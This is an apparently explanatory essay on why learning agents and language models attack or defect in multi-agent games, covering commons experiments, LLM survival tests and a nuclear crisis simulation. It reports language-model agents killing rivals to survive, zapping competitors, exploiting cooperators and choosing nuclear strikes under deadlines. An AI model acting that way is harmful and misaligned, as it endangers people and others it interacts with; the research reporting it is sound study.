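Agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, and cooperating is harder because the agent has to take account of its partner.

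A payoff table would not show this difference, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The result also suggests that more capable agents are better at learning whichever rewarding behaviour is difficult (attacking, in Gathering), but are not more or less aggressive in general. However, the researchers compared only two network sizes, both tiny by current standards.

In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. In Gathering, the extra experience apparently improved their dodging more than their aim.

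### Why agents learn to attack

Attacking is worthwhile in Gathering because four conditions hold:

1. The agent's reward depends on a resource.
2. A rival uses up some of the resource that the agent could otherwise have had.
3. The agent is able to remove the rival.
4. Removing the rival costs the agent less than it gains from the extra resource.

When a random shot early in training removes a rival, the agent collects more apples afterwards, and Q-learning credits part of that reward to firing. The agent learns to attack as a way to get more apples, and a designer who checks only whether attacks earn points will miss this incentive.

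If this explanation is right, removing any one condition should remove the reason to attack. Experiments have tested some of these cases more directly than others.

**Abundance.** When apples were very plentiful in Gathering, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because they couldn't pick the apples as fast as they grew back. Abundance didn't last in the commons studied by Perolat and colleagues, where twelve agents also gained no points for hits. Apples were plentiful for about the first 900 episodes, and the agents quickly learned not to fire. But as they got better at picking, they stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as much as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. Gradually, they also began to attack when apples were more plentiful.

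An agent that has enough apples now may still attack. In a commons, a rival that picks apples also reduces later growth, so an agent that has learned this has a reason to attack before the apples run low.

Abundance also made language models less likely to try to expel one another in a simulated fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a stock of fish for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. The agents could propose laws, written as short programs, including laws that expelled a member. In the harshest version, the fishery could not feed all five. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, proposals to expel someone almost disappeared. In 10 of 40 runs, all five agents survived to the end by sharing out the reserve. When there was no treasury, only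 one run in 40 reached the end with no agent starving.

In the versions of Harvest and Cleanup described earlier, agents lost 1 point, the value of one apple, each time they fired the beam, and selfish agents soon stopped using it. Short time-outs in Gathering had a similar effect because agents gained less from each attack.

In Rehm's fishery, a majority had to approve each expulsion. Across all versions of the game without a starting reserve, 16.9% of proposals would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every expulsion went through, so the vote prevented many removals. In a separate test, voters approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the same law would take effect only in a later crisis, so they weren't simply comparing gains and losses.

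When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents could not attack each other, but they often used up all the apples before the episode ended. They still competed for apples but no longer had a way to reduce the number of competitors.

In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models behaved similarly in a new version of Cleanup. The instructions gave the five agents no way to strike one another. In most teams, fewer and fewer agents cleaned as they gained experience. When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it did among copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained the most, exploiting Claude without any aggression.

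Agents may attack a rival less if it is useful to them. Results from Wolfpack suggest that agents will seek each other out if the reward for being together is large enough, but Leibo and colleagues measured joint hunting there, not attacks, so this is weaker evidence than the rest. A better test would add a beam like the one in Gathering and check whether agents used it less as the reward for hunting together rose.

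### Attacks that preserve a resource

The harvest recovered once the agents in the commons began to attack one another. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation that uses the Harvest game, describes this as sustaining the harvest by excluding competitors rather than by voluntary restraint.

To study exclusion more closely, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map and kept the others out. It collected more apples than they did and generally kept its own area productive, while the other eleven usually stripped the rest of the map. With no rivals in its territory, it could leave apples to regrow without losing them.

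When all the agents had beams, rewards were more unequal on maps with walled areas that had a single entrance, where it was easy to keep others out, than on maps with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to guard an area took most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one area was more productive than the others, the other agents never caught up. The reward per apple and the rules for the beam were the same on all these maps, so the walls alone changed how much an agent could gain by excluding others.

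The researchers also found that, late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that didn't, no matter how many others used it. The only equilibrium was therefore for everyone to attack. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents didn't use the beam and the rest did, so the group in this commons did best with some attacks, but fewer than self-interested agents would choose.

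### Melting Pot

In all these experiments, agents played with others that had trained alongside them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test how agents behave with players they have not met before. Each scenario combines a game, such as a commons, with a ready-made group of these players. The collection has since grown to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

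*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams entered agents for 51 scenarios they had not seen in advance. Each entry's score was its agents' average reward, adjusted for the range of results in each game. The researchers then estimated how well each entry handled scenarios that called for different cooperative abilities.

The top entries tended to do well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. According to the contest's organisers, the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have concentrated on scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

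These findings concern cooperation rather than attacks, but the contest score, like the reward in Gathering, does not record aggression. If a team's agents did well, the score alone would not show whether they drove the ready-made players away from a resource or shared it with them, but counts of attacks and time-outs would.

### Language models without a reward for attacking

The explanation above relies on agents learning from reward over millions of steps. Language models usually play without such training, so the four conditions may affect them differently.

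Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in a simulated world where every step uses energy and an agent with none left dies. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. An agent could share energy with the other, or attack, which killed the other agent and took its energy. The results included:

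| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when the prompt called it a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials with the standard prompt. Two smaller GPT models never attacked either. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials, so differences between individual models are uncertain.

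Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a sign that models acquire survival-oriented habits from their training data. Scarcity seems to matter, since agents spontaneously shared energy in versions of the world with more resources. But in the test without resources, five of the eight models never attacked, although an attack would have prolonged their survival. So an incentive to attack isn't enough to predict that a language model will attack. The test also differs from Gathering because the attacker receives the victim's energy directly, which makes the victim itself the resource.

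Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest is a closer parallel to Gathering and uses much newer models. It has five agents, apples of several colours and hidden rules about what each apple is worth. A "zap" sends another agent back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. According to the instructions, nobody gains or loses points from a zap, and each agent is scored only on its own points.

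The models attacked one another anyway. According to its log, one GPT-6 Sol agent had carried out a plan to zap another agent by step 10 of its first trial, and two others had hit it by step 40. In a team of five different models, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent noted that one rival was stripping the apple patches and added, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." The Claude agent was apparently trying to protect the apples, much as the only agent with a beam did in Perolat and colleagues' commons. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the models zapped one another, so these examples show only that attacks occurred.

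Despite the attacks, every team used up the apples before the end of each trial, although teams of only Claude Opus 5.5 took much longer to do so. The Claude teams averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Claude's advantage disappeared in the mixed team. Its notes show that it stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw that the others would take them.

### Policies written as code

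A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing each move itself. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write such programs for Gathering and Cleanup. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model then received feedback and revised the code three times. The feedback was only the average reward per agent in one condition, and the other added measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions, the model was told to maximise reward per agent.

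One program written for Gathering from reward alone divided the map into strips but also contained a detailed combat system. Its agents fired the beam whenever they could knock out a rival and chased rivals they had already hit once. Another program, written with the additional measures, gave each agent the area it could reach before the others and never fired the beam.

The combat code is surprising because the four conditions don't hold for a program that controls every agent. Taking apples from another agent doesn't change the average, and time spent fighting lowers it. The instructions introduced the task as a social dilemma and described how to tag rivals, so the model may have drawn on prior knowledge of such games. The feedback defined "peace" as the absence of aggressive beam use, with higher values meaning less aggression. The model may have written the peaceful code to raise this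 value, even though its stated objective was reward.

The two kinds of feedback led to almost the same harvests in Gathering, at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step for Gemini and 3.47 and 3.53 for Claude. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised Gemini's result from 1.79 to 2.75. The example code written with those measures assigned more agents to cleaning as pollution rose, while the code written from reward alone let only four particular agents clean. Gallego compared the Gathering programs by reading examples and did not report attack rates, so we don't know how common the combat code was.

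In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego let another AI agent redesign the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the code-writing model received. All four runs on Gathering, now with four players, produced programs that divided the map into territories. They collected about 2.5 apples per step, up from 0.03 to 2.42 at the start. Gallego points out that giving every player the same program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, because no player can choose to exploit the others. If different owners wrote the programs, each would again have a reason to add a combat system. Gallego leaves that case to future work.

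## Time horizon: patience, last rounds and deadlines

An agent that attacks in Gathering gives up apples now and collects extra ones later, so the value of the attack depends on how much later rewards count. Three features of a game can limit how far ahead an agent looks. A discount factor makes each later reward count for less, however long the game lasts. With a known last round, rewards keep their full value until that round and then stop. With a deadline, the result depends on the players' positions on a set date, such as who holds the most territory.

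A random ending works like a discount factor. When DeepMind trained its Diplomacy agents, games had a 5% chance of ending each year after the first two. A reward due one year later then has a 95% chance of arriving, so it is worth 0.95 times as much as the same reward now. If the agent also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per year, the combined factor is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

### How patience can support peace

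The standard argument for patience uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every later round.

A player who always cooperates against this strategy earns 3 per round, which is worth R/(1 − γ) in total at discount factor γ. A player who defects earns 4 once and 1 per round from then on, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

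γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Defect now and face retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the temptation T rises from 4 to 5, players need a discount factor of at least 1/2. If T stays at 4 but mutual defection gives 0 instead of 1, retaliation hurts more and a discount factor of 1/4 is enough.

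Patience makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both players defecting in every round, whatever happens, is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. For patience to sustain peace, each player must also notice a defection and respond to it.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose the same two players know that they will meet exactly ten times. Both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten regardless, so neither can reward or punish the other's choice, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation in the entire game, even for players who don't discount future payoffs at all.

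Besides a fixed length, the conclusion requires that both players know when the game ends, that each is confident the other will reason the same way, and that the single round has only one equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, two players who trust each other can cooperate in the last round, because neither gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the unravelling never starts. In Welfare Diplomacy the problem is milder, since its peace plan fails only if the players disarm two years before the end.

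An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot reason in this way. The agents in Gathering saw only the part of the map around them, not how many of the episode's 1,000 steps remained. They would therefore behave the same at the last step as at any other step with the same view.

### Attack as an investment

The opposite argument is that an attack can be an investment. Suppose that an attack lowers an agent's reward by 2 now and raises it by 0.5 in every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the later gains are worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is 1.17 when γ is 0.7 and 4.5 when γ is 0.9, so only the more patient agent attacks. In general, an attack that lowers reward by c now and raises it by g in every later step is worthwhile if γ is above c/(c + g), which is 0.8 in this example.

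More patient agents defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that patience mattered in Gathering because knocking out a rival brings only a delayed reward.

Discounting can reverse the result of the Gathering example from the previous section, in which an attacker gives up 0.05 apples per step for ten steps and then collects an extra 0.05 per step for 25 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the default in these experiments, the discounted loss is 0.48 apples and the discounted gain is 1.00, so attacking is worthwhile. At 0.9, the gain shrinks more than the loss because it comes later. The gain is then 0.16 and the loss 0.33, so the agent leaves its rival alone.

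This explanation doesn't carry over to Wolfpack, where defecting means hunting alone. Patient wolves waited for a partner less often than impatient ones. One would expect the opposite, because waiting brings a larger reward later. Leibo and colleagues offer no reason for the result.

Economists have modelled the same effect in wars between states. *Can the Shadow of the Future Harm Cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) and *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) consider rivals that cannot make binding agreements not to arm. A side that wins today is in a stronger position tomorrow, so the more the rivals value the future, the more they may gain from fighting.

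A simple example shows how this can happen between two equal and well-informed rivals. Each year they split a prize of 10 equally, and each spends 2 on arms to deter the other, which leaves it with 3. A war destroys this year's prize. Each side has an even chance of winning the war, and the winner takes the full 10 every later year, with no further need for arms. With a discount factor of γ, peace is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each side and war is worth 5γ/(1 − γ), so they fight if γ is above 0.6. At 0.5, peace is worth 6 and war 5. At 0.9, peace is worth 30 and war 45. A treaty that reliably disarmed both sides would give each of them 5 a year, which is better than war at any discount factor below 1.

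### What decides which argument applies

Patience gives more weight to whatever follows an attack. If the attacker goes on to enjoy a lasting gain, a patient agent has more reason to attack. If it faces lasting retaliation, a patient agent has less. The table extends the earlier example by supposing that the victim can retaliate and cost the attacker 1 in every later step:

| Discount factor | Net value of attack without retaliation | Net value of attack with permanent retaliation |
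|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.83 | −3.17 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 0.9 | +2.5 | −6.5 |

Brief retaliation may not deter an attack. If the victim retaliates for only three steps, the attack still comes out slightly ahead at 0.9 (by 0.06) and well ahead at 0.95 (by 4.8), because the gain outlasts the punishment. An attack that eliminates the victim removes the threat of retaliation.

The victim also needs a policy that treats an attacker differently from a peaceful neighbour. In Gathering, a player that had been knocked out could return and fire back, but its policy chose each action from the current image alone. It could not remember being shot, so it could not follow a rule such as "leave the other player alone until it shoots me". If it fired at its rival, it would also have fired at a peaceful rival in the same position.

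The way these agents learned was a further obstacle, because each treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about how the other's policy would change in response to its own. The standard argument therefore didn't apply, even though a discount factor of 0.99 is far above the prisoner's dilemma threshold of 1/3.

Lerer and Peysakhovich built a conditional cooperator for the game Coins that tracked its partner's defections and retaliated, and selfish agents learned to cooperate with it. It is therefore hard for a designer to choose a discount factor without also considering whether the agents can remember and respond to one another's actions. Making agents more patient without giving them that ability may simply make them better at giving up reward now for attacks that bring more later.

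### Language models and the chance of another round

Language models can read how likely a game is to continue and can see the other player's past moves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used this to test the standard argument in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After every round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

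With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, the threshold rises to 2/3 because a player can defect once and accept a single round of punishment. The chances of another round in the three settings were 90%, 75% and 25%, so theory allows cooperation in the first two and rules it out in the third.

In the main tournaments, 24 players met one another in every possible pairing. They started as two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two language models. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored above the average could gain copies and weaker ones could lose them. The models received the rules, the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far, along with instructions to maximise their total score.

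| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | not tested | not tested | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The figures are the shares of moves in which each model cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts. In the 75% setting, it never cooperated after the first round of a match, so nearly all of its opening moves must have been defections too. It made those moves before seeing its opponent play, which suggests it was responding to the stated odds and not just to hostile play.

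GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were expected to be shortest. In one explanation, it cited the 75% chance of the match ending, then chose to cooperate anyway to build trust. By the third phase of that tournament, no copies of it remained, while Gemini had grown from two copies to eight. Gemini eventually held 16 of the 24 places.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two other language models classify a sample of the players' explanations. In the 75% setting, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 146 of the 148 explanations on which the two classifiers agreed, compared with three out of ten for GPT-4o mini. In the 25% setting, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the cases where it mentioned the length of the game and 81.6% of those where it didn't. The explanations may not reflect what caused the choices, but Gemini's were consistent with its moves.

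The researchers ran each tournament only once, and cooperation rates also depend on the opponents, which changed from phase to phase as some strategies spread and others disappeared. But the gap between 2.2% and 95.7% is far too wide to come from chance matchups. The same short horizon made one model defect almost every time but didn't make the other cooperate any less. Defecting here only means picking the selfish option in a payoff table, so we can learn little about attacks from this experiment.

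### What a deadline adds

When players know which round is the last, they no longer fear being punished later for what they do in it. A deadline can also make restraint worthless, because a player that is behind on the final day loses everything it was trying to protect. Like a trailing Diplomacy player under winner-take-all scoring, it is better off taking any gamble than none.

Suppose a losing player has a 10% chance each turn of recovering by ordinary means. It could also launch a reckless attack that wins the game 40% of the time and loses it otherwise. With ten turns left, attacking at once gives it a 40% chance of winning. If it plays normally for nine turns and attacks only on the last, its chance is 1 − 0.9⁹ × 0.6, or about 77%. The player should therefore wait until the last turn to attack. Without a deadline, it could keep waiting for an ordinary recovery and might never need to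 attack.

An attack at the last moment also leaves the opponent no time to respond, and an opponent that has seen only restraint may not expect it. But if the player's position were getting worse each turn, the player would have a reason to attack sooner.

### A nuclear crisis with and without deadlines

Payne tested deadlines in the crisis simulation whose severity scale appears in the section on measuring aggression. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with the larger nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

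On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. They chose at the same time, without seeing each other's current move. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally rising one to three rungs on the ladder. Only the player who took the action learned that the rise was unintended.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models were told about. If neither side gained the 5-point lead that ended a game early, the side with more territory at the end won. The link between severity and territory described earlier applied in both kinds of game, so the rules rewarded escalation from the first turn in both.

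One rule favoured the actual use of nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities counted for no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat until one side had taken an action at the level of a limited nuclear strike, after which it counted in full. The models didn't see the severity scores, so they would have had to infer such effects from changes in the balance of territory.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
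|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| **Average severity of actions** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 went from winning none of its open-ended games to winning 75% of its deadline games. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. It took an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six open-ended games and in all eight deadline games. (These counts include its game against itself.)

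The other two models hardly changed. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions. Its win rate fell because its opponents, GPT-5.2 above all, played differently. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games. Its reversal therefore can't be explained by a change of opponents, even though it faced Claude in most of its open-ended games and Gemini in most of its deadline games.

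Some of GPT-5.2's explanations closely match the reasoning about deadlines. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it noted that it was behind, had no turns left to recover, and would certainly lose without a nuclear strike. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game outright.

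The models also differed from one another when there was no deadline. In one open-ended scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. Across the tournament, no model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of choices.

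In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, Gemini adapted to a short horizon and the OpenAI model did not. The pattern seems to have reversed in the crisis games, where GPT-5.2 changed the most and Gemini's average severity barely moved. Sensitivity to the horizon is evidently not a stable trait of one developer's models, although the two experiments are too different for a close comparison.

### What the 95% refers to

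The study's most widely quoted result is that nuclear escalation occurred in 95% of the games, but the figure is used for two different things. In the headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. Payne, quoted in the same press release, uses it for strikes with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Payne also writes in a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that such weapons were deployed in almost all games.

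In the study, both sides engaged in at least some nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games. At least one side took an action with a severity score of 450 or more, the level of a limited nuclear strike, in every game except the long, quiet one between two copies of GPT-5.2.

Payne calls this second category "tactical use", but it also includes the threats to destroy cities at 850 and 950, which involve no strike. He reports that models made such threats three times before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Models therefore probably used a nuclear weapon in between 17 and 20 games. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports that at least one nuclear weapon was fired in 20 of the 21 matches, which is slightly more than the published figures can support.

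Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical nuclear use and about half for strategic threats. These figures are close to the three models' average individual rates of 76% and 43%. The individual rates are lower than the 95% figure because they count only what each model did itself, whereas a game counts towards the 95% if either side crosses the threshold.

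Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents a second figure differently from the study, reporting that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the study, the 25% is the rate across all 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, including mere signalling. For actions at 450 or above, the rate is 18% in the main text and 14% (4 out of 28) in an appendix.

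Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three deadline games. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in the other. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes Payne for sometimes glossing over this, for instance when he describes GPT as willing to go to the maximum of 1,000. The accidents also inflate GPT-5.2's median peak in deadline games. If the actions it chose on those two turns were the highest it chose in those games, the median without the accidents would be about 790 instead of 900, still far above the 175 in open-ended games.

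### Deadline or scenario?

The four scenarios with deadlines also had different texts from the three without, and Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the texts. He still attributes the shift mainly to the deadlines, because each model behaved in a recognisable way across scenarios. That argument is not very strong, since the consistency of Claude and Gemini doesn't show which part of the new scenarios affected GPT-5.2.

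The texts themselves offer an alternative explanation:

| Deadline scenario | What the models read about the stakes | GPT-5.2's highest action in its two games |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral deposits, 15 turns | The side with more territory at the deadline wins everything | 450 and 725 |
| Standoff, 12 turns | Conventional forces are unlikely to bring a decisive result | 850 and 950 |
| Regime survival, 20 turns | Defeat means the end of the state, and all options must be considered despite the nuclear taboo | 725 and 1,000 |
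| First strike, 15 turns | Survival requires decisive nuclear action before the enemy attacks | 950 and 1,000 |

GPT-5.2 escalated least in the minerals scenario, whose text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the other three scenarios, the models read that conventional means might not be enough or that nuclear action might be necessary. The open-ended scenarios also had high stakes, including the loss of allies and national decline, but their texts didn't suggest that nuclear weapons might be needed. So part of the jump from 175 to 900 probably comes from what the models read about their options.

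The minerals scenario is the best evidence for an effect of the deadline. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 125 to 450 in open-ended games. But this was also the only scenario with an explicit winner-take-all prize. The result may reflect the combination of deadline and prize, and two games are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

The timing of the games gives mixed support for a deadline effect. Six of the twelve deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, as one would expect if losing players saved their most desperate moves for the end, but the other six ended earlier. GPT-5.2's two full-scale wars also differed in timing. It struck on turn 19 of 20 in the regime survival game, but on turn 5 of 15 in the first-strike game. The risk of being hit first explains the early strike better than the deadline does.

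A cleaner experiment would keep the scenario text the same and change only the time limit. Payne mentions something close to this. In earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even though it had read that its survival depended on striking first. If the texts were otherwise the same, this suggests the enforced deadline mattered a great deal. But he gives no figures for those rounds, and he does not list the scenario among those used in the nine open-ended games.

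## Rewards for intermediate steps

Even a patient agent, which values a win thousands of steps ahead, can learn only from wins that happen. In a complex strategy game, an agent that moves at random hardly ever wins, so it learns very little from most of its early games. Designers therefore often add a shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate events such as capturing territory or killing a unit. This extra reward can make attacks worthwhile for the agent even when the attacks don't help it win.

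### Why winning is often too rare

In the online game Generals.io, two players spread across a grid, seeing only the area around their own territory, and the first to capture the other's base wins. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewarded their agent only for the result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. On a full-size map the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent rarely finds the enemy's by chance. The researchers therefore began with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in stages as the agent improved. The trained agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so a complex game doesn't always require rewards for intermediate steps.

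Most designers reward intermediate steps, partly because a win at the end of a long game doesn't show which of thousands of actions helped. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compares three reward schemes for SMAX, a simulated battle between two teams. All three reward winning. One also rewards damage to enemies at every step, another also rewards each kill, and the third rewards only winning. Under the first two, an agent is rewarded for harming enemies even if it loses.

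### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaped reward that is safe in this respect. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state of the game. Whenever the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

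where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game, these payments cancel out. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only −Φ(start) remains, and nothing the agent does can change that. The policy that was best without the extra reward is therefore still best with it.

Suppose the potential is the number of supply centres a Diplomacy player holds, and γ is 1. Capturing a centre then gives a reward of +1, and losing one gives −1. A player that captures a centre, loses it and captures it again receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as if it had captured the centre once and kept it. With a plain bonus of 1 per capture, the player would receive 2. That bonus gives an agent a reason to let its neighbour retake the centre, and two such agents could keep recapturing it from each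 other all game, both collecting rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward that isn't based on a potential may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the game. They traced several well-known faults in shaped rewards to this cause.

Designers can easily overlook the requirement that the potential return to zero at the end of the game. If it doesn't, and a player finishes with ten centres, the player's intermediate rewards add up to the number of centres it gained during the game, so the designer has added a second scoring rule that rewards conquest.

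Even correct potential-based rewards can change what agents learn. In games with several agents, they preserve the equilibria but can affect which one the agents reach, according to earlier work cited by Wang and Soatto in *MiniHedgemony*, a student project at Stanford. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained a Generals.io agent using a potential that rose with the agent's land, army and castles relative to its opponent's. Self-play without this potential produced an agent that mostly massed its army and attacked, which experienced players could fend off. The agent trained with it built up an advantage, took fewer risks and won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped version.

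In this case, rewarding only wins produced reckless attacks, and the shaped reward made the agent less aggressive. The researchers describe the two styles but don't count attacks. The difference may partly reflect short training. When Straka and colleagues later compared the two kinds of reward, the shaped agents' win rate against the unshaped ones fell from 75% after about a day of training to 65% after two days.

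### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 pits two teams of five "heroes" against each other, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in 2019, chose about 20,000 actions per game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the events it received reward for, including these:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
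|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero that gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |

The designers modelled the intermediate rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, which guarantees that added rewards don't change the optimal policy. That guarantee doesn't apply here because, for example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it.

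Four further rules adjusted these numbers. Under one of them, the designers subtracted the five enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. This put a weight of −1 on the other team's results, making the reward zero-sum between the teams.

They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. A win is therefore worth about 830 gold at the start and about 3,860 gold after half an hour.

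A parameter called team spirit, τ, set how far teammates shared their rewards. Each hero received

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average.

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, that hero keeps 0.76 at τ = 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 1, when rewards are fully shared. The designers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low values helped agents early in training tell which of their own actions had earned rewards, while full sharing matched the aim of winning as a team.

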